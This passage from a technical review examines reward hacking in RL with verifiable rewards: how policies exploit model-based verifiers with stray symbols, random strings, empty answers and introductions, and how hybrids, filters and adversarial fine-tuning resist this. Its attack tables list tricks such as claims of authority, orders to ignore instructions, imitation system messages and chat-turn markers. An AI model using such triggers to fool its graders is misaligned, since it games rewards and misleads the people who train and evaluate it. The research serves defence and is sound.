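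In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, which replaced reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes. Training only on these answers did no better than rewarding format alone. No correction formula of this kind removes such errors, and Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. False negatives also complicated the experiment, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong replacement answers were correct.

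### Rejections that cluster on certain problems

Both corrections assume that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct response. If it instead rejects correct answers because of their form, the errors no longer average out. With the weights from the example, a correct answer always gets +0.2 if the verifier can parse its form and −0.8 if it can't. If a problem's answer has no form the verifier can parse, every rollout gets −0.8, whether it is right or wrong.

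Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this kind of clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if errors are scattered independently and 1 if a verifier always errs on all of a group's responses or on none. It came to 0.53. In statistical terms, eight responses then carry as much information about the verifier's errors as

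8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs and 0.09 for those with stray whitespace. It was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and similar forms, and 0.69 for square roots. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the rejections in Xin's earlier audit, but they vary from one response to the next. A problem whose answer is an interval calls for an interval in every correct response.

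Xin notes that part of the correlation may reflect difficulty, because a group's responses all answer the same problem, but did not separate difficulty from the other cause. The calculation also used the verdicts of rule-based verifiers rather than the human labels Xin collected for another part of the study. No model was trained, so the effect on learning is still unknown.

The same false-negative rate does more harm when the errors are concentrated on particular problems. If a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers at random, it will reject all four correct rollouts in a group only once in 625 cases. If it instead rejects every correct answer on a fifth of the problems, the rate is still 20%, but J is zero on those problems and the policy learns nothing from them, however long it trains.

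Rejections clustered on some problems may be tolerable if the remaining problems teach the same skills. Gupta and Joshi describe programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points, presumably because scattered flips reach many more groups. Clustered rejections are more worrying when they remove a whole type of answer or most of the hard problems.

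### How much recall to give up

For small random errors, the equation from Rad and colleagues implies that one wrongly accepted response slows learning as much as one wrongly rejected response. If the policy answers a share s of its problems correctly, one percentage point of false-positive rate therefore slows learning as much as (1 − s) / s points of false-negative rate. That is 19 points at 5% accuracy, four at 20%, and a quarter of a point at 80%.

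The tradeoff changes when the policy exploits the verifier. The stricter rule in the first section removed 12 false positives but rejected another 100 correct answers. If the 12 were random, the rule would slow learning by about a fifth. If their shared trigger had spread to 300 responses, the rule would block 300 wrong rewards and 100 correct ones. That count understates the benefit, because a spreading trigger also changes what the policy learns.

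On the decimal sums from Egashira and colleagues, the programming keyword did far more damage than randomly rejecting half of all correct answers. Giving up a good deal of recall to close a loophole like that is therefore worthwhile, provided the rejected correct answers are scattered across problems.

Rejecting correct answers harms training much more on hard problems. The equation treats groups as very large, so it leaves out groups in which the verifier accepts no correct rollout. The table shows the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one accepted correct answer.

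| Policy's chance of solving the problem | No correct answers rejected | Half rejected at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% | 18% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% |

The loss of recall removes about a tenth of the useful groups on a problem that the policy solves half the time, and nearly half of them on the harder problems. The harder problems matter most late in training, because the policy already gets every rollout right on many of the easier ones.

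An overall recall figure can hide this loss. Suppose the policy solves 5% of the hardest quarter of its problems and 80% of the rest. If a rule rejects half of the correct answers on the hardest quarter and none elsewhere, its recall is still 99%, because so few of the correct answers come from that quarter. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest, though it worked without reference answers and the study did not use it in training.

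A designer can check for this before the run by marking the same sampled rollouts under the old and new rules, then reviewing those that only the new rule rejects. The key measure is how many groups lose their last accepted correct answer, counted separately for easy and hard problems. If this happens to a large share of the hard groups, the rule is probably too strict in that form, even if it closes a real exploit. Rewriting those problems so that the rule can parse their answers would keep both the protection and the training signal. Where that isn't possible, a narrower rule aimed at the trigger is better than one that rejects a whole form of answer.

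## Combining a rule-based verifier with a model

A model can often recognise correct answers that strict rules reject. A hybrid verifier uses both rules and a model, as TinyV did when it rechecked the answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. But the model also gives the policy something new to exploit, and the risk depends on how the designer combines the two verdicts.

### Accepting if either accepts, or only if both do

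A hybrid can accept an answer if either verifier accepts it, or only if both do. Let R stand for the rules and M for the model. If the two make their mistakes independently, the hybrid's error rates are:

| Hybrid accepts if | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either accepts | 1 − (1 − FPR_R)(1 − FPR_M) | FNR_R × FNR_M |
| Both accept | FPR_R × FPR_M | 1 − (1 − FNR_R)(1 − FNR_M) |

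A hybrid that accepts an answer when either the rules or the model accepts it has all of the model's false positives, whether or not the two make mistakes independently. Most hybrids run the model only on answers the rules reject, which saves computing time but gives the same verdicts as running both on every answer. The model still judges nearly every wrong answer, because the rules reject nearly all of them.

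The table shows the effect for 1,000 rollouts, 400 of them correct. It uses the MATH-500 error rates from Cai and colleagues given earlier. The rules had no false positives and a 10.4% false negative rate, while the model had a 33.6% false positive rate and a 16.2% false negative rate.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 358 | 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
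| Model alone | 335 | 202 | 62% | 0.50 |
| Either accepts | 393 | 202 | 66% | 0.65 |
| Both accept | 300 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 |

Both ways of combining the rules with the model are worse than using the rules alone. Requiring both to accept an answer only loses correct answers here, because the rules had no false positives to remove. Requiring only one to accept it recovers 35 correct answers but also lets in 202 wrong ones, so 85% of the answers that only the model accepts are wrong.

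Adding a model to an either-accepts hybrid raises J only if it recovers more recall than it adds false positives:

FNR_R × (1 − FNR_M) > (1 − FPR_R) × FPR_M

In this example the left side is 0.104 × 0.838 = 0.087, so the model's false-positive rate would have to be below 8.7%. The fewer correct answers the rules miss, the more accurate the model has to be.

The two hybrids differ most when the policy finds a trigger that makes the model accept any response. The either-accepts hybrid then accepts every response with the trigger, so its J is zero for those responses. The both-accept hybrid accepts only the ones that the rules also accept, so its J for those responses is the same as that of the rules alone. However, it can't recover correct answers that the rules reject, and recovering them is usually the reason for adding a model.

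Requiring both the rules and the model to accept an answer makes more sense when the rules also accept wrong answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Human annotators judged 168 cases in which Math-Verify and the OpenAI model o3 disagreed, and found 93 of the answers wrong. Since o3 made only ten mistakes, Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The team sampled both directions of disagreement equally, so these counts don't give an error rate. But a hybrid that needs only one verifier to accept would reward all 83, since it never sends them to the model.

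### What a small model recovers

Huang and colleagues tested hybrids first on fixed responses and then in training. For the fixed test they took 1,000 problems from each of four training collections and had GPT-4o mark responses against the reference answers. Its marks agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the recall of the three rule-based verifiers, whose precision was close to 1 throughout:

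| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl, mainly compares strings | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math, parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify, parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

These figures are for responses from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Recall was higher on responses from weaker models, probably because they solve fewer of the problems with complicated answers. The rules may therefore reject a growing share of correct answers as a policy improves.

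Huang and colleagues then paired Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not trained as a verifier. Alone, this model recognised only 77% of the correct DeepScaleR answers. They suggest that small models overthink easy comparisons. Together, the two verifiers recognised 96.8%, compared with 93.5% for Math-Verify alone.

Combining Math-Verify with a model recovered fewer correct answers than the formula for independent errors predicts. Math-Verify missed 6.5% of correct answers and the model missed 22.6%, so together they should have missed 0.065 × 0.226 = 1.5%. But the model recognised only half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, which gives 0.065 × 0.5 = 3.3%, close to the measured 3.2%. The two verifiers tend to miss the same answers, so a designer should measure the model's recall on the answers the rules reject, where it is lower than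 its overall recall.

The hybrid was slightly less precise than the rules alone. On DeepScaleR, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.4%, and on Skywork-OR1 from 1.2% to 4.6%. A weaker policy would give more wrong answers and raise these shares.

### Training with the hybrid

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 1,024 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The model-based verifier checked only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. At each checkpoint, they used GPT-4o to grade responses to 1,000 training problems, which gave an oracle reward to compare with the training reward.

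Besides the original small model, they tried two models fine-tuned for verification, General-Verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The latter is their own fine-tuned version of the small model. The first two columns of results show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
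|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the original small model | 57.3 | – | – |
| With General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the original small model to the rules raised the DeepScaleR average by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. More training with the rules alone did not close the gap. Much of the gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. Rules can grade AIME's whole-number answers reliably, so the policy had learned more than how to write answers in a form the rules recognise. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

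To fine-tune the small model, the team collected its verdicts, kept about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on those. Its average precision and recall both rose, as described earlier, but on DeepScaleR recall rose from 0.50 to 0.58 while precision fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69.

Near step 450 of the DeepScaleR run, the training reward jumped while the oracle reward fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. The policy had started submitting single stray symbols or long strings of random characters as answers. The figure of 55.6 does not reflect the collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint. At one point the paper names R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B as an unaffected verifier when it should name the original small model.

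The fine-tuned verifier also failed in the other two runs. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged around step 400. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers science and finance as well as mathematics, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. The policy's best score in that run was slightly below its score before training.

There was little sign of this on the fixed test. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.986 when paired with the original small model and 0.983 when paired with the fine-tuned one. That difference doesn't show how many problems each false positive works on. A stray symbol can be accepted on many problems, like the shared wrong answers that spread in the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues. They advise auditors to check whether the model already gives an accepted wrong answer on many problems.

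### Thirteen kinds of exploit

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers directly for weaknesses by replacing the answers to 471 DeepScaleR problems with text that did not answer the problems. They used 13 kinds of text, starting from the two that the policy had found. The table shows how often four of the verifiers accepted each kind.

| Kind of text | Original small model | Fine-tuned small model | General-Verifier | xVerify-3B-Ia |
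|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Random characters | 20.8% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Single words of agreement | 9.3% | 11.5% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Repeated agreement | 8.5% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Text in another language | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Claims of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| Claims to have checked the answer | 25.5% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 1.1% |
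| Ready-made verdicts | 5.3% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Orders to ignore instructions | 10.0% | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Imitation system messages | 1.7% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Web-page markup | 13.6% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| LaTeX markup | 1.3% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 13.8% | 24.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Average | 12.3% | 18.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning made the small model easier to fool with 11 of the 13 kinds of attack. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-72B accepted 12.0% of attacks on average, about as many as the original small model. Qwen2.5-72B itself accepted 1.2%.

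The fine-tuned verifier has the worst average, which matches the training runs, but the individual rates don't explain why only this verifier failed. The original small model accepted random characters twice as often as the fine-tuned one and stray symbols nearly as often, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the original model would be less safe with a stronger policy.

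An average success rate can also understate how well the most effective variants of a trigger work. In a healthy run on the same problems, the policy earned a reward of about 0.55. A trigger that worked on only 30% of problems would earn less than that, so training would be unlikely to favor it over correct answers. The policy probably found variants that worked much more often than the average in the probe.

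A low acceptance rate in one test is weak evidence that a verifier is safe, because the rate also depends on which inputs the test uses. General-Verifier accepted stray symbols only 5.9% of the time here, but it accepted 66.8% of the blank responses that Zhao and colleagues used.

### A verifier that gives only its verdict

The discriminative xVerify models were by far the hardest to fool, so Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia as the model in another hybrid run on DeepScaleR. At the seven checkpoints they report, up to step 550, the training reward was never more than 0.004 above the oracle reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at the end.

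This is good evidence against a large exploit, though the run lasted only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed. The gap between the rewards is also a net figure, so a hybrid that wrongly accepted 3% of responses and wrongly rejected another 3% would show no gap. The team reports only AIME results for this run, so the policy can't be ranked against the other hybrids' averages.

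Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness. One is that xVerify doesn't write out any reasoning, which a misleading answer could distort. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned verifier received a single stray symbol, described it as an expression containing the correct number and accepted it. In another, it received random characters, copied them and declared them equivalent to the reference answer without argument. Misled reasoning explains the first error better than the second.

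Generative verifiers also differ too much from one another for the reasoning to be the whole cause. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 3.7% of the probe's texts on average and Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 22.8%, although both wrote out their reasoning. General-Verifier also reasons, but the policy did not exploit it in any of the three runs.

A verifier that doesn't reason before its verdict may still be exploitable. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a yes-or-no verifier in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses, although such a verifier may still reason before its verdict. They also cite cases of policies exploiting reward models that score reasoning steps. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that reward models that output only a score are prone to exploitation because they don't reason. But such models usually have no reference answer, whereas xVerify can compare the response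 with one.

The other explanation is that training a verifier only to separate right from wrong teaches it to ignore irrelevant features. This is plausible, but the training data could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify on 43,204 examples from 15 models of very different strength, and people checked the harder mathematical ones. Their labelling rules also count an irrelevant response as wrong even if it contains the right answer. By contrast, the fine-tuned small model learned from one strong model's responses to only 1,000 problems, and few of those responses were probably nonsensical.

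Another difference is that the prompt for models without verification training included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, while the prompt for the fine-tuned small model did not. Size and model family are less likely causes. The smallest xVerify has only half a billion parameters and accepted 0.1% of the probe's texts. It is built on a Qwen model, while xVerify-3B-Ia is built on Llama.

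To separate these causes, someone would have to train one base model twice on the same examples, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict, and then use each as a reward. Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their results support using xVerify over the generative verifiers they tested, but don't establish that every discriminative verifier is safer.

A model verifier may be almost as accurate without reasoning as with it. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a verifier, it marked 95.8% of mathematical responses correctly without reasoning and 95.9% with it. Reasoning raised the cost of marking the test set from $13.09 to $20.15.

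### Narrowing what reaches the model

A designer can also place a filter between the rules and the model. The hybrid then accepts an answer if the rules accept it, or if it passes the filter and the model accepts it. If g is the share of correct answers rejected by the rules that pass the filter, the hybrid's false-negative rate is

FNR_R × (1 − g × (1 − FNR_M))

With the rates from the MATH-500 example, the either-accepts hybrid rejects 1.7% of correct answers. A filter that wrongly blocks a fifth of the answers the model is meant to recover raises this to 3.4%, still far below the 10.4% for rules alone. The filter can be strict because it only checks answers that the rules have rejected.

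Passing the model only the extracted answer keeps it from seeing persuasive text elsewhere in the response and from giving credit for a correct intermediate result when the final answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier saw only the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, but the policy still exploited it by putting the exploit in the answer itself. They did not compare this with passing the full response. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a fixed test of about 4,000 science and mathematics questions and found verifiers highly sensitive to the difference. That result concerns accuracy and doesn't show which choice is safer in training.

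A limit on the answer's length would have blocked the long random strings but not the single symbols. A fixed limit could also block long formulas, so a limit proportional to the reference answer's length is safer. Huang and colleagues didn't test such a limit as a defence.

Rejecting empty answers before they reach the model creates no false negatives, since an empty answer is never correct. In the yes-or-no experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, this filter would have removed the 88% of false positives that were empty responses. The policy might then have learned to use another trigger, and neither they nor Huang and colleagues report a run with this filter.

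Rejecting every answer that the rules can't parse is too strict, because many of the correct answers a model recovers are in ordinary language. A milder filter could require a number when the reference answer is a number, and at least one word or mathematical term otherwise. This would block stray symbols, but some random strings contain numbers and words, so the filter also needs a length limit.

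A related measure did work in training, although not in mathematics. *Gaia2* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks with software tools. When its team used the verifier as a reward, the policy learned to put increasingly complicated code into its actions, which overwhelmed the model-based part of the verifier. The team then added a check on response style to every task, which stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

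Logging which verifier accepted each answer can help people find exploits, though it doesn't block them. The fixed test on DeepScaleR implies that the original small model contributed only about 4% of the hybrid's accepted answers. The rules reject stray symbols and random strings, so every such answer that the model accepts would add to the model's share. If that share rises quickly, a person can read a sample of the answers that only the model accepted.

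*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a verifier on many altered responses and inspecting those on which a strict and a permissive version disagree. In a hybrid, the rules are the strict version and the whole hybrid is the permissive one, so the answers worth reading before training starts are those the rules reject but the hybrid accepts.

### Better classification, similar reward

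xVerify is much more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed responses. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, Math-Verify marked 86.7% of mathematical responses correctly, while the 14 xVerify models marked between 94.6% and 96.6% correctly. Across all types of question the gap was about 31 points, because the test included multiple-choice and classification questions that Math-Verify isn't designed to mark.

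xVerify helped much less as a reward. In the GRPO runs described earlier, using it instead of Math-Verify raised both policies' scores by only 0.8 points, and the gain in mathematics alone could be larger or smaller.

Such a difference is expected because the fixed test includes responses from many models and extra examples with unusual answer formats, whereas a single policy can learn the format its verifier accepts. A better classifier helps the policy only when it changes which rollouts in a group receive the reward.

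The hybrids with General-Verifier show a similar pattern. The table compares the gain over Math-Verify alone with Math-Verify's recall on the same collection.

| Training data | Recall of Math-Verify | Gain from adding General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 94% | 2.0 points |
| Skywork-OR1 | 88% | 1.9 points |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 47% | 3.6 points |

The comparison is rough because the last gain was measured on a different benchmark. Even so, the rules missed about eight times as many correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified as on DeepScaleR, but the gain was less than twice as large.

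A model that checks the answers the rules reject is hardest to justify on a dataset with only integer answers. The rules should recognise nearly every correct answer, so the model would find almost none that they missed, but it would still receive nearly every wrong answer. The model is more useful when many reference answers are sets, intervals or phrases, but even then a policy trained with a model it can exploit may end up worse than one trained with the rules alone.

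## Training a model-based verifier to resist exploits before the run

Fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' small model easier to fool, perhaps because its training examples included little nonsense. An obvious remedy is to add nonsense responses, labelled as wrong, to the verifier's training data before the run. The main difficulty is choosing examples that also protect against exploits nobody has seen yet.

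### A policy that wrote only introductions

Zhao and colleagues started from a failed run. They used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from a general collection, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the team gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only a two-word heading announcing its reasoning, and nearly all the others were one-sentence introductions with no solution. The verifier marked about 90% of these responses correct.

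To see how common the weakness was, the team ran the tests mentioned earlier with ten responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock openings in four languages. The first two columns of results average over the ten responses, and the last column gives the worst result for any one response on any of five question sets. NaturalReasoning is a set of open-ended questions from many fields.

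| Verifier | Accepted on MATH | Accepted on NaturalReasoning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 87.7% | 76.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 78.7% | 62.3% | 90.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 2.6% | 57.7% |
| Omni-Judge | 23.4% | 16.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 20.2% | 53.6% |
| General-Verifier | 13.8% | 6.1% | 87.0% |
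| o1 | 6.3% | 4.8% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Larger models did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with people's barely more often than chance. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had fairly low rates and agreed well with people, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

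### Truncated solutions as wrong answers

To resist these exploits, the team trained two Master-RM verifiers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on an expanded dataset. They started with the training data of an earlier verifier, Multi-sub RM, which consists of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had marked right or wrong. They then sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve each step by step, and added only the first sentence of each solution to the data. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong because the first sentence usually restates the task without answering it. None of the ten test responses appeared among these sentences.

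Multi-sub RM uses the same base model as Master-RM-7B but was trained without the truncated sentences, so comparing the two shows the sentences' effect. On MATH, they make almost no difference because ordinary training alone cut the base model's rate from 22.1% to 0.1%. On NaturalReasoning, adding them lowered the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Adding so many wrong examples could have made the verifier too strict. To test for this, the next table shows agreement with people's verdicts on 500 responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test set (not the VerifyBench described earlier), and on its harder version.

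| Verifier | Agreement with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | – | 66.95% | 76.00% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 67.65% | 50.20% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | 95.15% | 86.80% |

Master-RM-7B also had a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o, the same as Multi-sub RM, so the truncated sentences did little harm to ordinary accuracy. However, these figures don't measure the false-negative rate separately.

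Zhao and colleagues conclude that Master-RM is safe to use in RLVR, but they tested it only offline. They do not report using it to train a policy or to repeat the run that had collapsed.

### Sorting exploits by how they work

Truncated sentences cover one kind of exploit. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) looked for a wider range by automatically searching for short, natural-sounding text that changes a verifier's verdict from no to yes. They then used this text to fine-tune verifiers.

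They focused mainly on Omni-Judge, an eight-billion-parameter verifier built on Llama 3. Its training pool contained 265 strings found by searching other Llama models. Simple rules sorted the strings into nine classes by mechanism. Some imitate the markers that separate chat turns, some copy a heading from the verifier's prompt, and others are short fragments of ordinary text or formatting. Two language models, given only brief definitions of the classes, sorted the strings almost identically.

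The classes were very uneven, with two holding 230 of the 265 strings and five having only two strings each. The team built 10,000 fine-tuning examples for each verifier, half correct and half wrong, and about 3,330 of the wrong ones contained an exploit. If every string is used equally often, a class of two strings appears in about 25 examples. The team's alternative is to pick a class at random and then a string from within it, which raises the number to about 370.

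The remaining wrong examples were ordinary wrong answers. Some exploits appeared alone, and others were placed inside a sentence that looked like the end of a solution. The correct examples were reference answers with a short lead-in.

The table shows results for three verifiers. The false-positive rate here is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts at least one string in the pool. The unfamiliar strings came from searches on other model families.

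| Verifier and fine-tuning | Training strings | Unfamiliar strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, none | 99.1% | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| Omni-Judge, strings equally often | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Omni-Judge, classes equally often | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Multi-sub RM, none | 4.8% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, strings equally often | 1.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Multi-sub RM, classes equally often | 2.9% | 0.6% | 100% |
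| Qwen3-30B-A3B, none | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, strings equally often | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, classes equally often | 3.8% | 0.6% | 99.9% |

When fine-tuning used every string equally often, Omni-Judge learned to reject every string in its training pool but became no better at rejecting unfamiliar ones. On a set of questions from many subjects, its false-positive rate rose from 34% to 72%. Nearly all of those false positives came from copies of the reference-answer heading, a class with two strings in the training pool. Using each class equally often instead brought the rate on that set down to 17%. Balancing the classes made no real difference for the other two verifiers.

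The hardened verifiers rejected at most 0.1% of correct answers, but the test was easy because it used the reference answer itself, in a format used during fine-tuning. It doesn't measure how often the verifiers reject an equivalent answer written in another form.

### Ten strings against fifty

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Omni-Judge on smaller selections from the pool:

| Strings used for fine-tuning | Unfamiliar strings accepted | Correct answers accepted |
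|---|---|---|
| 5, each from a different class | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread across classes | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, mostly from two classes | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that worked on most problems | 98.2% | 100% |
| The 10 test responses from Zhao and colleagues | 15.0% | 100% |
| All 265, classes equally often | 10.0% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on ten strings that covered all nine classes left the verifier with a false-positive rate of 4%, while fine-tuning on the ten most effective strings from the same pool left it with 98%, far worse than no fine-tuning. The most effective strings tend to resemble one another, so a verifier can learn to reject them without learning anything about the rest. Five strings were too few, because the verifier then rejected one correct answer in six.

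The result for 50 strings is harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute it to imbalance, since 41 of the 50 strings came from two classes. But those classes made up an even larger share of the full pool, and using all the strings in that pool equally often gave a rate of only 32%. Each row comes from a single fine-tuning run, so chance may have contributed. The same experiment on Multi-sub RM gave rates of 0.5% to 1% whether it used five strings or 50.

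The exploit classes also have to reflect how the exploits work. When the team grouped the strings automatically, either by wording or by the problems on which they fooled the verifier, and used each group equally often, Omni-Judge accepted unfamiliar strings on more than 96% of problems. All these versions still rejected nearly every string they had been trained on. A designer who tests a hardened verifier only on its training exploits could therefore approve one that is worse than the original.

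Li and colleagues describe Zhao and colleagues' ten responses as the training recipe for Master-RM, but Zhao and colleagues used them only for testing and trained Master-RM on 20,000 truncated sentences. The row labelled with those responses is therefore not a test of Master-RM.

### Ten runs with each verifier

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues then trained a policy against a hardened verifier. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and the verifier was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Each run used GRPO on 500 problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per step, for a total of 8,000 responses. They did ten runs with the original verifier and ten with the hardened one, on both MATH and GSM8K. The MATH runs with the original verifier are the yes-or-no experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe.

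| | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False positives per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Precision | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Responses counted as correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Runs ending in responses under 30 words | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

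False positives fell on both datasets by more than chance would easily explain. The count of collapses is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed once it has 200 false positives, only 2.5% of its responses. On GSM8K, two of the three collapsed runs had 236 and 275 false positives, and the verifier's precision in them was still about 80%. The third had 5,629 false positives in 8,000 responses. With only ten runs in each group, the difference between three collapses and none could also be chance.

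Three of the 20 runs with the hardened verifier still failed by ending in very short responses, including empty ones in one GSM8K run, although such responses no longer earned much reward.

The measure of correctness is also rough, because a response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. A wrong solution that happens to contain the right number therefore doesn't count as a false positive. The comparison between the two verifiers is more reliable than the individual figures.

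Most of the improvement came from rejecting empty responses, which accounted for 11,594 of the 13,190 false positives with the original verifier. In one run on MATH, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, then shortened them until it was writing nothing by step 170. With the hardened verifier, only 74 false positives were empty responses. Li and colleagues take this drop as a sign that hardening protects against more than the strings in its pool.

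But the rule against empty answers described earlier would have blocked those responses without any fine-tuning. Excluding them, the original verifier made about 80 false positives per run and the hardened one about 30. That is still a clear reduction, but a fairer test would add the rule to both verifiers and compare their remaining false positives.

The runs also don't test whether sorting exploits by mechanism helps, because this hardened verifier came from the version of fine-tuning that used strings equally often. The team tried to test sorting with Omni-Judge as the reward, but the policy never wrote the strings that fool Omni-Judge, so even the original version did not collapse and there was nothing to compare. The evidence for sorting therefore comes only from fixed tests. The team also used only one training algorithm, trained only on mathematics, and did not train a larger policy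 against the hardened verifier.

Hardening takes little computing time compared with a long training run. For each model and dataset, a search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning took 24 minutes for Omni-Judge and about eight hours on four GPUs for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Cleaning the verifier's input

Input cleaning can remove some exploits from a response before the verifier reads it. A model-based verifier receives the response within one long text built from a template, so a response that imitates part of the template can mislead the verifier about where the response ends. For example, a marker that opens a new turn can make the policy's text look like the verifier's own verdict, and a second reference-answer heading can make the verifier use the policy's guess instead of the stored answer. Cleaning deletes or neutralises these markers and headings.

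Whether this helps depends on which kind of text fools the verifier. Li and colleagues removed every test string that contained a special symbol, a speaker's name, an answer heading or a word that could serve as a verdict. On the remaining strings, Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Omni-Judge was mostly vulnerable to imitations of the template, but Qwen3-30B-A3B also accepted plain language. One ordinary conversational opening fooled it on 85% of MATH problems.

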